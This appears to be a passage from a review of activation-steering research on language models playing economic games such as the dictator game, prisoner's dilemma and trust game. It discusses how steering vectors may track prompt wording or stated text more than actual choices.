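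Despite its label, a direction can also affect the answer rather than the motive. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) built vectors for a persona's gender and age and for features of the dictator game, again in Llama-3.1-8B. Ma then kept only the part of each vector that pointed from giving nothing towards giving $10. Injecting these parts substantially changed how the variables related to the model's decisions. Because Ma chose the parts for that purpose, the result shows a way to control the decision but gives little evidence about whether the model represents a reason to give.

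### A direction that depends on two words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) found a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that almost completely controls the model's next move in the prisoner's dilemma. Without intervention, the probability of cooperation was 39%. Setting the activations' position along this direction, in one layer and at one token, moved the probability anywhere from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text.

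However, the direction does not behave like a general wish to cooperate. In the stag hunt, pushing the model the same way made it more likely to hunt hare, the uncooperative choice. When the researchers repeated their method on new prompts, the new vectors were very similar to each other but had almost no similarity to the original. Fixing the position along a new vector never raised cooperation above 51%.

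The names of the moves mattered a great deal. The table shows how often a model cooperated with a copy of itself when it answered without reasoning. The last two columns differ only in what the prompt called the two moves.

| Model | Standard prisoner's dilemma | Neutral story, rescaled payoffs | Same, with moves called Circle and Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 100% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 100% | 52% |
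| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 89% | 47% |

In the late layers of Llama-3-8B, the probability of cooperating rose sharply whenever the prompt used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", but this rise disappeared with neutral names. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar rise with the original words, but the researchers did not intervene in either model. The apparent cooperative motive in these models may be largely a response to the word "Cooperate". Anyone who extracts a cooperation vector from prompts with those labels should test it on prompts without them.

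### Steered words and steered moves

Steering can change what a model says about a choice more than it changes the choice itself. Sun and Zhang steered a model in a game where it decides how much to pay someone it has harmed. The strongest altruistic steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave the first model's answers, but raised the payment by only half.

In a trust game with a partner who had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering with a forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving but its choices less forgiving. A researcher who read only the text would have thought the vector worked. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and sent about $30 as a cautious first step, whereas the unsteered model tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and stress the possible gain from investing.

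Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects from others. These changed its predictions about the other player more than the vectors for its own behaviour did, so the two kinds of vector are at least partly separate. In the trust game, the steered Llama-3.1-8B may have become either more generous or more optimistic about its partner, because even a selfish player should send everything if it expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount.

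Most of this work steers a single decision. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave their model a made-up history of 5 to 24 rounds but measured only its next move. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) applies steering to repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but its vectors represent personality traits, which are less specific than motives.

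A repeated game against tit-for-tat would be a good test of a selfishness vector. A selfish player that knows its partner's strategy should cooperate until the last round, whereas a vector that only makes defection more likely would make the model defect throughout. The same model should also play with a selfish prompt and no steering, because a small model might not work out that cooperating is the better plan even if the vector had given it a selfish goal.
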